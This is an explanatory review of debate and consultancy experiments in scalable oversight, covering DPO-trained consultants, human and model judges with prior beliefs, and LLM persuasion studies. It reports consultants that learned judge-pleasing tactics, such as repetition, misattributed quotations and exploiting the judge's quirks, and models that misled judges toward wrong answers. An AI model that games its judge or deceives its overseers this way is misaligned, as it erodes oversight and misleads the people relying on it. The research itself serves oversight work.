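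Standard DPO would record only that opening 2 was better. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use the size of the difference, so they turned the two scores into a target probability that the first speech is preferable:

*P* = σ(γ(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores, γ sets how much a difference in score matters, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) converts any number into a probability. For consultancy, γ is 10. The difference of 0.15 between opening 2 and opening 1 gives a target of 82%. A difference of only 0.01 would give 52%, so near-ties have little effect.

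The model being trained has an implied preference too, which depends on how far training has changed the probability of each speech:

*Q* = σ(β(log[π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)] − log[π(*y*₂)/π₀(*y*₂)]))

In this formula, π(*y*) is the probability that the current model writes speech *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the same probability for the model before DPO. The setting β, which was 0.5, limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The main part of the loss is the cross-entropy between the two preferences:

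−*P* log *Q* − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *Q*)

This is smallest when *Q* equals *P*. In the example, that happens when the ratio of opening 2's probability to opening 1's is about 20 times what it was before training. A small extra term favors raising the probability of the better speech, since training could otherwise reach the minimum just by making the worse one less likely.

The researchers also tried two other rewards, the logarithm of the judge's confidence and the logarithm of the odds. In head-to-head tests, the model trained on the plain confidence beat both alternatives, winning a little under 60% of the time.

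One round of training used 7,512 pairs, three for each side of 1,252 questions, so half the consultant's practice was in defending wrong answers. The researchers then had the improved consultant write new speeches, combined these with the first set, and trained again from the supervised version. They trained the debaters in the same way, except that the transcripts also contained an opponent's speeches.

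### A higher win rate and the same accuracy

Arnesen and colleagues tested versions of each model from different points in training on 433 new questions from the HARD subset. Before DPO, the judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time. They suspect the rate was low because the judge had learned from speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo, and was sceptical of a consultant that was weaker or simply unfamiliar. The paper gives the rate after DPO as 50% in one place and 52% in another.

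The judge's accuracy didn't improve. It averaged 68% across versions of the consultant, with no detectable relationship to how often the consultant won. By contrast, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only supervised training. The reported *p*-value is below one in a million, which probably reflects a trend across many versions, since a four-point difference on 433 questions would be weak evidence by itself.

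Arnesen and colleagues don't report separate win rates for correct and incorrect consultants, but we can estimate them using the formulas for *p_c* and *p_i*. The last two rows are derived by assuming that accuracy was 68% at both points.

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Overall win rate, *w* | 36% | 50% |
| Accuracy, *a* | about 68% | about 68% |
| Win rate when correct, *p_c* (derived) | about 54% | about 68% |
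| Win rate when incorrect, *p_i* (derived) | about 18% | about 32% |

If the final win rate was 52%, the last two figures become 70% and 34%. Sampling error matters more, because an accuracy of 68% measured on both sides of 433 questions has a margin of error of about three points, and each point of error moves *p_c* and *p_i* in opposite directions. When accuracy is flat, the formulas require both win rates to rise by as much as the overall one, so the equal rise of 14 points is not a separate finding.

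The closest published split for comparison comes from Michael and colleagues, whose human judges supplied some of this judge's training data. The trained Llama consultant's estimated 32% when incorrect falls between GPT-4's 13% and the human consultants' 40%. Its 68% when correct is below both GPT-4's 74% and the human consultants' 88%. The estimates therefore look plausible for a weak consultant, though the judges and formats differ.

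Training raised the rate at which an incorrect consultant deceived the judge from less than one time in five to nearly one in three. A developer looking only at accuracy would have missed this, because the judge also accepted more correct answers after training.

These results also bear on whether incorrect consultants gained more from best-of-N selection in earlier work because of honesty training or because of a credulous judge. Arnesen and colleagues' judge initially rejected almost half of the correct consultants, so both correct and incorrect consultants had room to improve, and they seem to have improved about equally. This fits with a credulous judge having caused much of the difference in the earlier work. But honesty training could still have contributed, because supervised training on persuasive speeches for both sides may already have taught Llama to defend false answers, leaving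 less for DPO to add.

Roger had expected further optimisation to increase the ratio of correct consultants' odds of winning to incorrect consultants' odds, even if the percentage gap shrank. In the derived figures, that ratio fell slightly, from about 5.3 to 4.5. A two-point rise in accuracy would cancel the fall, so it's unclear from the data whether the advantage of arguing for the correct answer really weakened.

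### What the consultant learned

The fully trained consultant used 70% fewer quotations than it had before DPO, although the amounts varied so much that this trend was barely significant. The debaters, by contrast, quoted 96% more words. The consultant also became repetitive. In the final version, 98% of the material quoted in the second speech had already appeared in the first, even though it had been asked for something new. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants repeated only 2% of their quotations.

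In the published transcripts, the consultant's second speech can add little to its first. One question asks what most motivated a character named Burnett to collect a 99th body from space, and the consultant has to argue that he saw a way to end a war. Before DPO, its second speech included two new quotations, though neither had much to do with the war. After DPO, its second speech repeated the first word for word. It also put its two quotations in ordinary quotation marks instead of the special markers that trigger the software's check. If the researchers counted only marked quotations, this change of format could explain some of the decline they measured.

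In another transcript, the question is why a character called Skkiru thinks an official has rigged a lottery. The trained consultant argues that the official was jealous, and quotes the line "You've had your eye on her for some time" three times in one speech, attributing it first to the official and then to the woman he supposedly desires. The line is evidently Skkiru's accusation against the official, but the software marks it as verified because the words appear in the story.

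Arnesen and colleagues suggest why tactics like these would leave accuracy unchanged. A consultant can repeat a claim, or make it without evidence, as easily for a false answer as for a true one. If the tactic is equally persuasive in both cases, it raises *p_c* and *p_i* together. In a debate, the judge also hears an opposing speech that may contain better evidence, so the same tactic should be less effective.

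To test whether the new skills worked on another judge, the researchers showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o. For debaters, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so versions that did better with one judge nearly always did better with the other. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. The researchers take this as a sign that the consultant had learned quirks of its judge, much as Radhakrishnan's debater had when its judge stayed fixed.

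The correlation may also be weak because an untrained GPT-4o agrees with most consultants, as the untrained GPT-4-Turbo did. The consultants' win rates would then all be high and close together, and small random differences would weaken the correlation. Debaters' win rates can't all be high, because one side has to lose each debate. The repetition is more direct evidence that training favoured tactics with little value to a judge.

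### Two consultants instead of one

A debate gives the judge three things that a consultancy doesn't: the case for the other answer, the chance to compare the two cases side by side, and each expert's replies to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated the effects of these with two new baselines that used the same trained consultants.

In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge evaluates a consultancy for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. Suppose the judge is 40% confident in the correct answer after hearing the case for it, and 20% confident in the wrong answer after hearing the case for it. In ordinary consultancy, the judge rejects both consultants, so it is right once and wrong once. In ensembled consultancy, the 20% confidence in the wrong answer counts as 80% confidence in the correct one. Averaging this with the 40% gives 60%, so the ensemble gets the question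 right.

In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both sets of speeches together and gives one verdict. The consultants still never see each other's arguments.

The researchers also divided the questions by difficulty. They asked the debater, before DPO, to choose which answer to defend, and counted a question as easier if it chose the correct one, which it did 66% of the time.

| Method | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
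|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These figures are averages over the different versions of each model. Debate has a nine-point advantage over ordinary consultancy, and seven of those points remain when the experts have no contact with each other and no practice against an opponent. This supports the complaint by Sudhir and colleagues that beating an assigned consultant mostly shows the value of hearing both sides.

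Ensembled consultancy also provides some evidence about Roger's proposal. The average favours the correct answer exactly when the judge is more confident after the case for the correct answer than after the case for the wrong one, which is Roger's condition for a reward-seeking consultant to choose the truth. The 72% is therefore a rough estimate of how often the condition held on these stories, based on one attempt at each case. A consultant trained to choose its own side might do better, because training would average out lucky and unlucky attempts. But it would first have to learn which case the judge would prefer, and this model had no such training.

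On the harder questions, judges in ordinary consultancy were right 56.7% of the time, so consultants arguing for the correct answer won only about 13 percentage points more often than those arguing for the wrong one. On the easier questions, the gap was 47 points. Debate's small lead over double consultancy came almost entirely from the harder questions. More skilled debaters improved judges' accuracy on both groups of questions, while more skilled consultants had no significant effect on either.

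### Replies that made no measurable difference

The remaining two-point gap between double consultancy and debate could come from the debaters' replies or from their training. To separate these, Arnesen and colleagues trained new models for a format with only one speech per side. Neither expert can reply, so the judge sees the same kind of transcript in debate and double consultancy. The only difference is that the debaters trained to beat an opposing speech, while the consultants trained to persuade the judge on their own.

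At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants, although the difference from the final consultant wasn't significant. Training against an opposing argument therefore seems to have helped even when the debaters couldn't answer it.

The judge was as accurate with one-speech debates as with two-speech debates, so the replies didn't measurably help. One reason may be that some replies gave the judge little to learn from. In a published debate about what a man wanted to ask his girlfriend, one debater quotes the man's rehearsed line about needing a wife "for at least a year or two". The other replies that this quotation isn't in the story, then gives the same line as what the story actually contains.

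Replies might still be useful with better debaters. The result also comes from a task where the first speeches already reveal much of the hidden evidence. Elasky and colleagues later tested a different form of double consultancy on programming problems, where the judge could see everything. Two consultants each wrote and defended their own solution, and the judge labelled each solution correct or incorrect. With the larger pair of models, adding the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, which wasn't significant. With the smaller pair, macro-F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.638.

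These consultants chose their own answers, so both could defend the same mistake. On QuALITY, the second consultant always argued for the other answer and could quote passages that the first had left out. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic read the proposed solution before saying whether it was right, so its opening statement was already a response. With the larger pair of models, that statement alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.846 and the full exchange gave 0.833, so further rebuttals didn't help there either. On tasks without hidden evidence, a critic's first response may therefore serve the same purpose as the second set of quotations on QuALITY.

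### A small model on one task

The consultant, an eight-billion-parameter model, was far less capable than its judge, which was built on GPT-4-Turbo. The consultant's main advantage in persuading the judge was that it could read the story. The usual concern in scalable oversight is the opposite case, in which the system knows more than its supervisor and also reasons better. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge.

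The training was also modest. It updated only a small set of added weights and ended after two rounds, with the consultant winning only about half the time. The results don't show that *p_c* and *p_i* would keep rising together. If *p_c* approached 100% while *p_i* was still climbing, accuracy would have to fall, as it did with Khan and colleagues' more persuasive consultants. In the one-speech format, accuracy rose slightly as the consultant improved, but the trend was too noisy to distinguish from no change.

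*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* criticises earlier work in general for using weak models and for never training debaters that could choose their own position. Kenton and colleagues removed the assigned sides when they trained larger models on mathematics in 2026. In his 2024 talk, Michael pointed out that the experiments had shown debate could make a supervisor more accurate, but not that this supervision could train models to give more accurate answers, which is the eventual aim. Arnesen and colleagues' consultant couldn't have learned to give more accurate answers, because it had to defend an assigned answer in every training session.

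## Human judges with prior beliefs: studies of 2025 and 2026

The judges in the QuALITY experiments began with no opinion about the answer, but supervisors outside the laboratory usually have one. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer may then confirm a judge's mistake or try to talk the judge out of a correct belief.

### COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had firm views. They surveyed 650 people in the United States about it and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

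The researchers used 121 claims with known answers. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judge first said whether a claim was true or false and rated their confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for its assigned verdict over three rounds, citing web pages from a pool that mixed reliable sources with misinformation. The judge could question GPT-4o but had to rely on its account of the sources. After the three rounds, the judge answered again.

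| Condition and judges | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, all judges | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Debate, all judges | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |

The sceptics were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges at the start, so a judge's general attitude to the pandemic only weakly predicted whether they would be right about a particular claim. Whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer mattered more.

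| Consultant | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the judge | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Correct, disagrees with the judge | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| Incorrect, agrees with the judge | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
| Incorrect, disagrees with the judge | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges switched sides in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them. That makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. When the consultant was incorrect, about half of the judges who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one.

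The table also gives the consultant's win rate, meaning how often judges agreed with it, before and after it spoke. GPT-4o's win rate rose from 62% to 84% when it defended the correct answer and from 39% to 63% when it defended an incorrect one. These gains of 22 and about 24 points nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy hardly changed.

### Why the coin flip pulls judges towards 50%

Let *u* be the share of judges who start out right. Half of them meet an incorrect consultant, which converts a fraction *h*. Half of those who start out wrong meet a correct consultant, which converts a fraction *g*. If nobody turns against a consultant who agrees with them, accuracy afterwards is

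*a* = *u* + ½[(1 − *u*)*g* − *uh*]

As on Kenton and colleagues' closed tasks, judges who are mostly right have more to lose than to gain. Consultancy leaves accuracy unchanged only when starting accuracy *u* equals *g*/(*g* + *h*), and it lowers accuracy when *u* is higher. With Rahman and colleagues' rates for all judges (*g* = 75% and *h* = 51%), the break-even point is about 60%. Their judges started at 61.4%, so their accuracy should have barely changed. At the same rates, a group starting at 90% would fall to about 71%, and one starting at 10% would rise to about 41%.

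That second group would have gained 31 points without becoming much better at telling true arguments from false ones. Judges who defer completely are right 50% of the time, whatever they believed at first, so deference alone can raise the accuracy of people who start out wrong. It would also lower the accuracy of people who start out right.

The formula also explains the difference between mainstream and sceptical judges. Correct consultants converted similar shares of the mistaken judges in each group (78% of mainstream judges and 72% of sceptics), but incorrect consultants converted 61% of the mainstream judges who had been right and only 39% of the sceptics who had been right. The break-even points are therefore about 56% and 65%. The mainstream judges started above theirs and lost accuracy, while the sceptics started below theirs and gained accuracy. However, the groups' final accuracy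 did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.11), so it is too early to conclude that sceptics are better at judging a lone advocate.

### Debate mostly protected correct answers

Rahman and colleagues divided the judges into three bands by initial confidence. Among judges who started out right, between 27% and 41% in each band were wrong after a consultancy, compared with 12% to 20% after a debate. Judges who started out wrong were about as likely to correct themselves in either condition, and none of those differences was significant. On these claims, the opposing expert mainly stopped judges from abandoning a correct answer.

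Consultancy also worsened judges' calibration. Their Brier score, on which lower is better, rose from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy but fell from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate. A judge who reported 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy. Mainstream judges who began and ended a consultancy with the wrong answer became about 20 points more confident in it, compared with 10 points in debate.

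The comparison with debate has a weakness that gets little attention in the paper's main text. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected, which may account for some of debate's ten-point advantage. But these differences can't explain why the same judges were no more accurate after a consultancy than before it.

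### Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues avoided the practice problem by giving each person only one session, and they picked subjects on which people would have weaker opinions, such as mirror-image molecules, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. A judge first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The judge then chose between two specific statements that followed from these. In this example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the other was that the country funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.

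Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will lean towards the second statement, which is false. Across the human experiments, people's general beliefs matched their specific answers about two-thirds of the time. The consultant, Claude Opus 4.5, had to keep its defence of the assigned statement consistent with the matching general statement.

Of the 507 participants, 80 judged a consultancy and 92 judged a debate about the same question they had answered beforehand. The rest took part in group discussions or answered a different question after the debate.

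| Condition and general belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 57.8 | 72.7 |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57.0 | 74.4 |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55.3 | 66.2 |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61.2 | 69.6 |
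| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |

Debate's gain was significant (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy made no detectable difference to accuracy but raised confidence by 16 points, more than debate did.

As a group, people with a false general belief didn't benefit from consultancy, though many changed their individual answers. Of the 41 judges who started with the right specific answer, 18 abandoned it, and of the 39 who started with the wrong one, 16 corrected it. These changes nearly cancelled out, as the formula predicts for a group that starts near 50% accuracy and meets a consultant who is equally persuasive on either side.

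The debate group's initial accuracy was ten points lower, mostly because its members with false general beliefs were right only 20% of the time. A lower start leaves more errors to correct, so comparing the two groups' changes in accuracy favors debate. One way to adjust for this is to apply each condition's switching rates to the same initial accuracy. In debate, 4 of the 38 judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer, and 19 of the 54 who started out wrong switched to the right one.

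| Starting accuracy | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| 41.3% | about 47% | 57.6% |
| 51.3% | 48.8% | about 63% |

Debate still leads consultancy by 10 to 14 points, so the unequal start doesn't seem to explain the result. The pattern is the same as in the COVID-19 study. Consultancy corrected 41% of wrong answers, compared with 35% for debate, but it also turned 44% of right answers wrong, compared with 11% for debate.

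The groups were small, and the nine-point difference between their final accuracies (48.8% and 57.6%) has a margin of error of about 15 points. The researchers also raised pay during the project, and debate judges earned about £17 an hour compared with £11 for consultancy judges, which could have affected how carefully they read.

Consultancy did not raise the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges, who started at 51%. Human judges in the QuALITY studies started at about the same level and reached between 74% and 80%, but they could ask for verified quotations. Carro and colleagues' judges had no such check, and most knew too little about the subject to notice an invented detail.

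### A model judge with an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, as the judge. Without instructions about what to believe, it answered most questions correctly before seeing any arguments. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy (*p* = 0.041) and from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate (*p* = 0.068). The opposing expert in debate did not clearly reduce the loss of accuracy.

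To get judges who started out wrong, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into the model's instructions.

| Belief in the judge's instructions | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 92% | 75% | 91% | 93% |
| False | 11% | 21% | 13% | 8% |

Consultancy moved both groups towards 50%. Debate moved each group slightly further towards its initial belief, though neither shift was significant on its own. The likely reason is that a biased judge in a debate always hears an advocate for its own side and can adopt that advocate's arguments, while half of the biased judges in a consultancy hear only the case against their belief. This is one of the few results in which judges were more accurate after consultancy than after debate (21% compared with 8%), but a judge who deferred completely to the consultant would have reached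 50%.

Some of the changes in judges' answers had little to do with the consultant. In the group with a false belief, 22 answers were right at the start, and 16 of those became wrong. Only about 11 of the 22 would have faced a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, so several judges must have abandoned a right answer that the consultant was defending. They may have gone back to following their instructions to answer from an assigned perspective. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a tension in those instructions, which also told judges to revise that perspective if the arguments were strong enough.

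Consultancy also affected the confidence of model and human judges differently. Sonnet 4's confidence fell by about six points when it had an assigned belief, while people's rose by 16. For a more direct comparison, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same claims as people under the same conditions. After consultancy, its verdicts matched the human ones 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Giving it a human judge's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs raised agreement to 65%. A model's response to a lone advocate is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond.

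### When the prior belief is trust in the model

A judge can also begin with an opinion about the expert. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the AI system was right most of the time but not always. The system gave its own answers, which were right 75% of the time, and the researchers didn't assign it any wrong ones.

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then talked with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting the model's original answers. On the questions where the model's original answer was wrong, people got the right answer in 72 of 192 conversations. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people noticed that the model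 contradicted itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. The researchers point out that a model that lied competently wouldn't make such contradictions.

Half of the participants also read a prepared argument for each answer before the conversation, which made them defer less. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, though that analysis was unplanned, and there was no significant gain overall. A second argument seems to help for the same reason as in the COVID-19 study, by reducing the influence of the side that would otherwise speak alone. When that side is right three times out of four, there are fewer errors to prevent.

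The second study gave people a much better chance to check the AI's answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, showed them GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, and asked them to research each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, although the group was too small to rule out a modest difference.

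Research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This happened even in the later part of the study, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. The researchers suspect that people took support for any one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. In a consultancy, a judge who asks for more evidence and receives a true but irrelevant fact could make the same mistake.

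### Do newer models still argue badly for falsehoods?

In the 2023 study, GPT-4's incorrect arguments often revealed the correct answer, which left open how well people would judge against a more skilled liar. The most direct test is a persuasion study by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which amounts to an assigned consultancy with money at stake. Of its 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. The quiz had ten two-option questions drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts.

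Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and either worked alone or chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

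| Persuader | Quiz taker followed it to the right answer | Quiz taker followed it to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human persuader | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than people, by 10 points when arguing for wrong answers and 3.5 when arguing for right ones. But quiz takers working alone were already right 70.2% of the time, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise, and odds account for this better than percentages. When Claude defended the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4%, which doubled the odds of a correct answer. When it defended the wrong one, accuracy fell to 55.1%, which nearly doubled the odds of an error (a factor of 1.9). Measured by odds, Claude was about equally persuasive in both directions. The human persuaders multiplied the odds by about 1.5 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones.

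Across assignments to argue for right and wrong answers, quiz takers with Claude as their persuader averaged 68.8% accuracy, slightly below the 70.2% of those who worked alone. Quiz takers with human persuaders also averaged 70.2%.

A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and included some different question types. Participants were 75.3% accurate on their own, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer, and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. DeepSeek was more persuasive than the earlier study's human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. That comparison is less secure because participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

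The next table compares how often judges chose the wrong answer with and without an incorrect consultant. For the two quiz studies, the first column is the error rate of people who worked alone.

| Study and incorrect consultant | Wrong without or before the consultant | Wrong after the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | about 50% | 40% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 50% | 13% |
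| Liu and colleagues, paid persuaders | 30% | 38% |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 45% |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 | 25% | 42% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 39% | 63% |

On QuALITY, judges with an incorrect consultant gave fewer wrong answers than they would have by guessing, but in the later studies they gave more. Part of this change must come from the tasks, because it also appears when the persuaders are human. QuALITY judges knew that a coin flip decided whether the consultant argued for the right answer, and they could ask for verified quotations. Quiz takers had neither advantage.

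Comparing models with people inside each study removes most of that problem. GPT-4 was much worse at lying than the human experts of 2023, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at it than the paid persuaders. But the paid persuaders were also a weaker comparison group. The earlier experts were mostly trained debaters, whereas the paid persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Whether models persuade better than people in general is still unsettled. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes conflicting results and attributes much of the variation to context.

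Even with these reservations, it no longer looks safe to assume that AI consultants are as clumsy as GPT-4 was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4o, all from 2024, misled large numbers of people on instruction alone, without being trained or selected for persuasiveness. The results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, suggest a stronger effect. Carro and colleagues don't split their human results by which side the consultant argued. If half of the judges in each group faced a consultant who disagreed with them, and nobody turned against one who agreed, then Opus converted roughly 18 of 20 judges who had been right and 16 of 20 who had been wrong. The true rates are probably lower, since some people turn against a consultant on their own side.

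Liu and colleagues also examined what made Claude persuasive. It used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and a higher density of these words was associated with more agreement. This explained only part of Claude's advantage, and the researchers treat the finding as exploratory. If it holds, sounding certain is another tactic a consultant can use to argue for the right or the wrong answer, like the repetition that Arnesen and colleagues' consultant learned.

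Quiz takers became harder to fool as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than people and lost about one point per question. Nearly all of the decline came when Claude defended wrong answers, where agreement fell by 1.6 points per question. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their later agreement with Claude averaged 60.5%, down from 72.6%. Agreement with human persuaders did not fall after a similar failure. A measured deception rate therefore depends partly on how often the judge has already seen the consultant be wrong. Rahman and colleagues' judges completed between six and seven consultancies each on average, while Carro and colleagues' judges encountered Opus only once and had no chance to learn.

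## Single advocates that were not assigned a wrong answer

Researchers use a model assigned the wrong answer by coin flip to represent one that gives wrong answers without being told to, either because it is mistaken or because misleading the judge earns it more reward. Some studies have instead let a single model produce its own answers and defend them. Their results show how closely a model assigned the wrong answer resembles the models it represents.

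### Defending its own solutions

Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a problem and write two speeches defending its solution. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model read the solution as a critic and chose whether to agree with it, so neither copy was assigned a side.

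The experiment used 976 competitive-programming problems, where a solution had to pass hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where it had to match a hidden grid exactly. The table gives the share of problems each model solved alone and the change in the judge's score when a critic took part.

| Task | Expert (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
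| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The score is macro-F1. Let *A* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *R* the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and *E* the number of mistaken verdicts of either kind. Then

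macro-F1 = ½[2*A*/(2*A* + *E*) + 2*R*/(2*R* + *E*)]

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.41, because it rejects no wrong solutions. A judge that accepts 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 30 wrong ones is right 75% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.69. Macro-F1 depends on how many solutions are wrong, unlike accuracy when a coin flip decides which answer the AI argues for, so these scores aren't comparable with the percentages in earlier consultancy studies.

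The consultant's speeches barely affected the judge. For two of the programming pairings, adding the speeches changed macro-F1 by between −0.015 and +0.032 across several combinations of judge and instructions. By contrast, the assigned consultants in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study made at least two of four judges less accurate than they were alone on tasks where the judge could see everything. The comparison is loose because the judges here had already read a proposed solution, which may have persuaded them more than the speeches did.

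On the three pairings where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. Judges did so 7 to 10 percentage points less often in debate than in consultancy, and they rejected correct solutions about equally often in both. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more valuable correction for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, since it tended to reject correct solutions when it saw only a solution, and the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance of correct ones by 33 points.

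The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on instructing the judge to treat the consultant's defence as biased and to trace an example through the code before deciding. When the researchers removed these instructions, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774, the debate score hardly changed, and the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, explain that the instructions had made the judge reject many more correct solutions without catching a matching number of wrong ones.

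### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic provides a "usable advantage". The critic has to be better at classifying solutions than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also did less checking when there was a critic. gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of the consultancies it judged correctly, but in only 31% of the debates it judged correctly. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. The three judges that benefited checked in at least 91% of debates. The expert was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that difference doesn't explain why critics helped in only three.

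The researchers tested the need for a better critic more directly by giving the larger Qwen model's transcripts to a stronger judge. With the original instructions, this judge scored 0.801 from the solution alone, compared with 0.661 for the previous judge, and debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to about three. The evidence that the judge's checking matters separately is weaker. Checking declined on the same two pairings where the critic had no advantage, so more careful judges might not have gained anything there.

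Elasky and colleagues describe a case in which the critic helped. The task was to build a rooted tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. With a critic pointing out the true minimum, the judge rejected it. The judge confirmed that a three-node tree can't have a total of 3, because the minimum is 5.

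On another problem, gpt-oss-20B received an equally good objection, that the program failed when *n* = 0. The model wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program didn't contain, and dismissed the objection.

Nothing suggests that the consultants in these two cases were trying to deceive anyone. They made mistakes that the judges missed, and no one had trained them to win a judge's approval.

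### Rewarding a model for the judge's approval

Kenton and colleagues added that training in their 2026 study of RLAIF. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of those judgments that found the final answer correct. The judge stayed fixed, and the correct answers were not used in training. In effect, the model was an open consultant that took no questions and was rewarded for convincing the judge.

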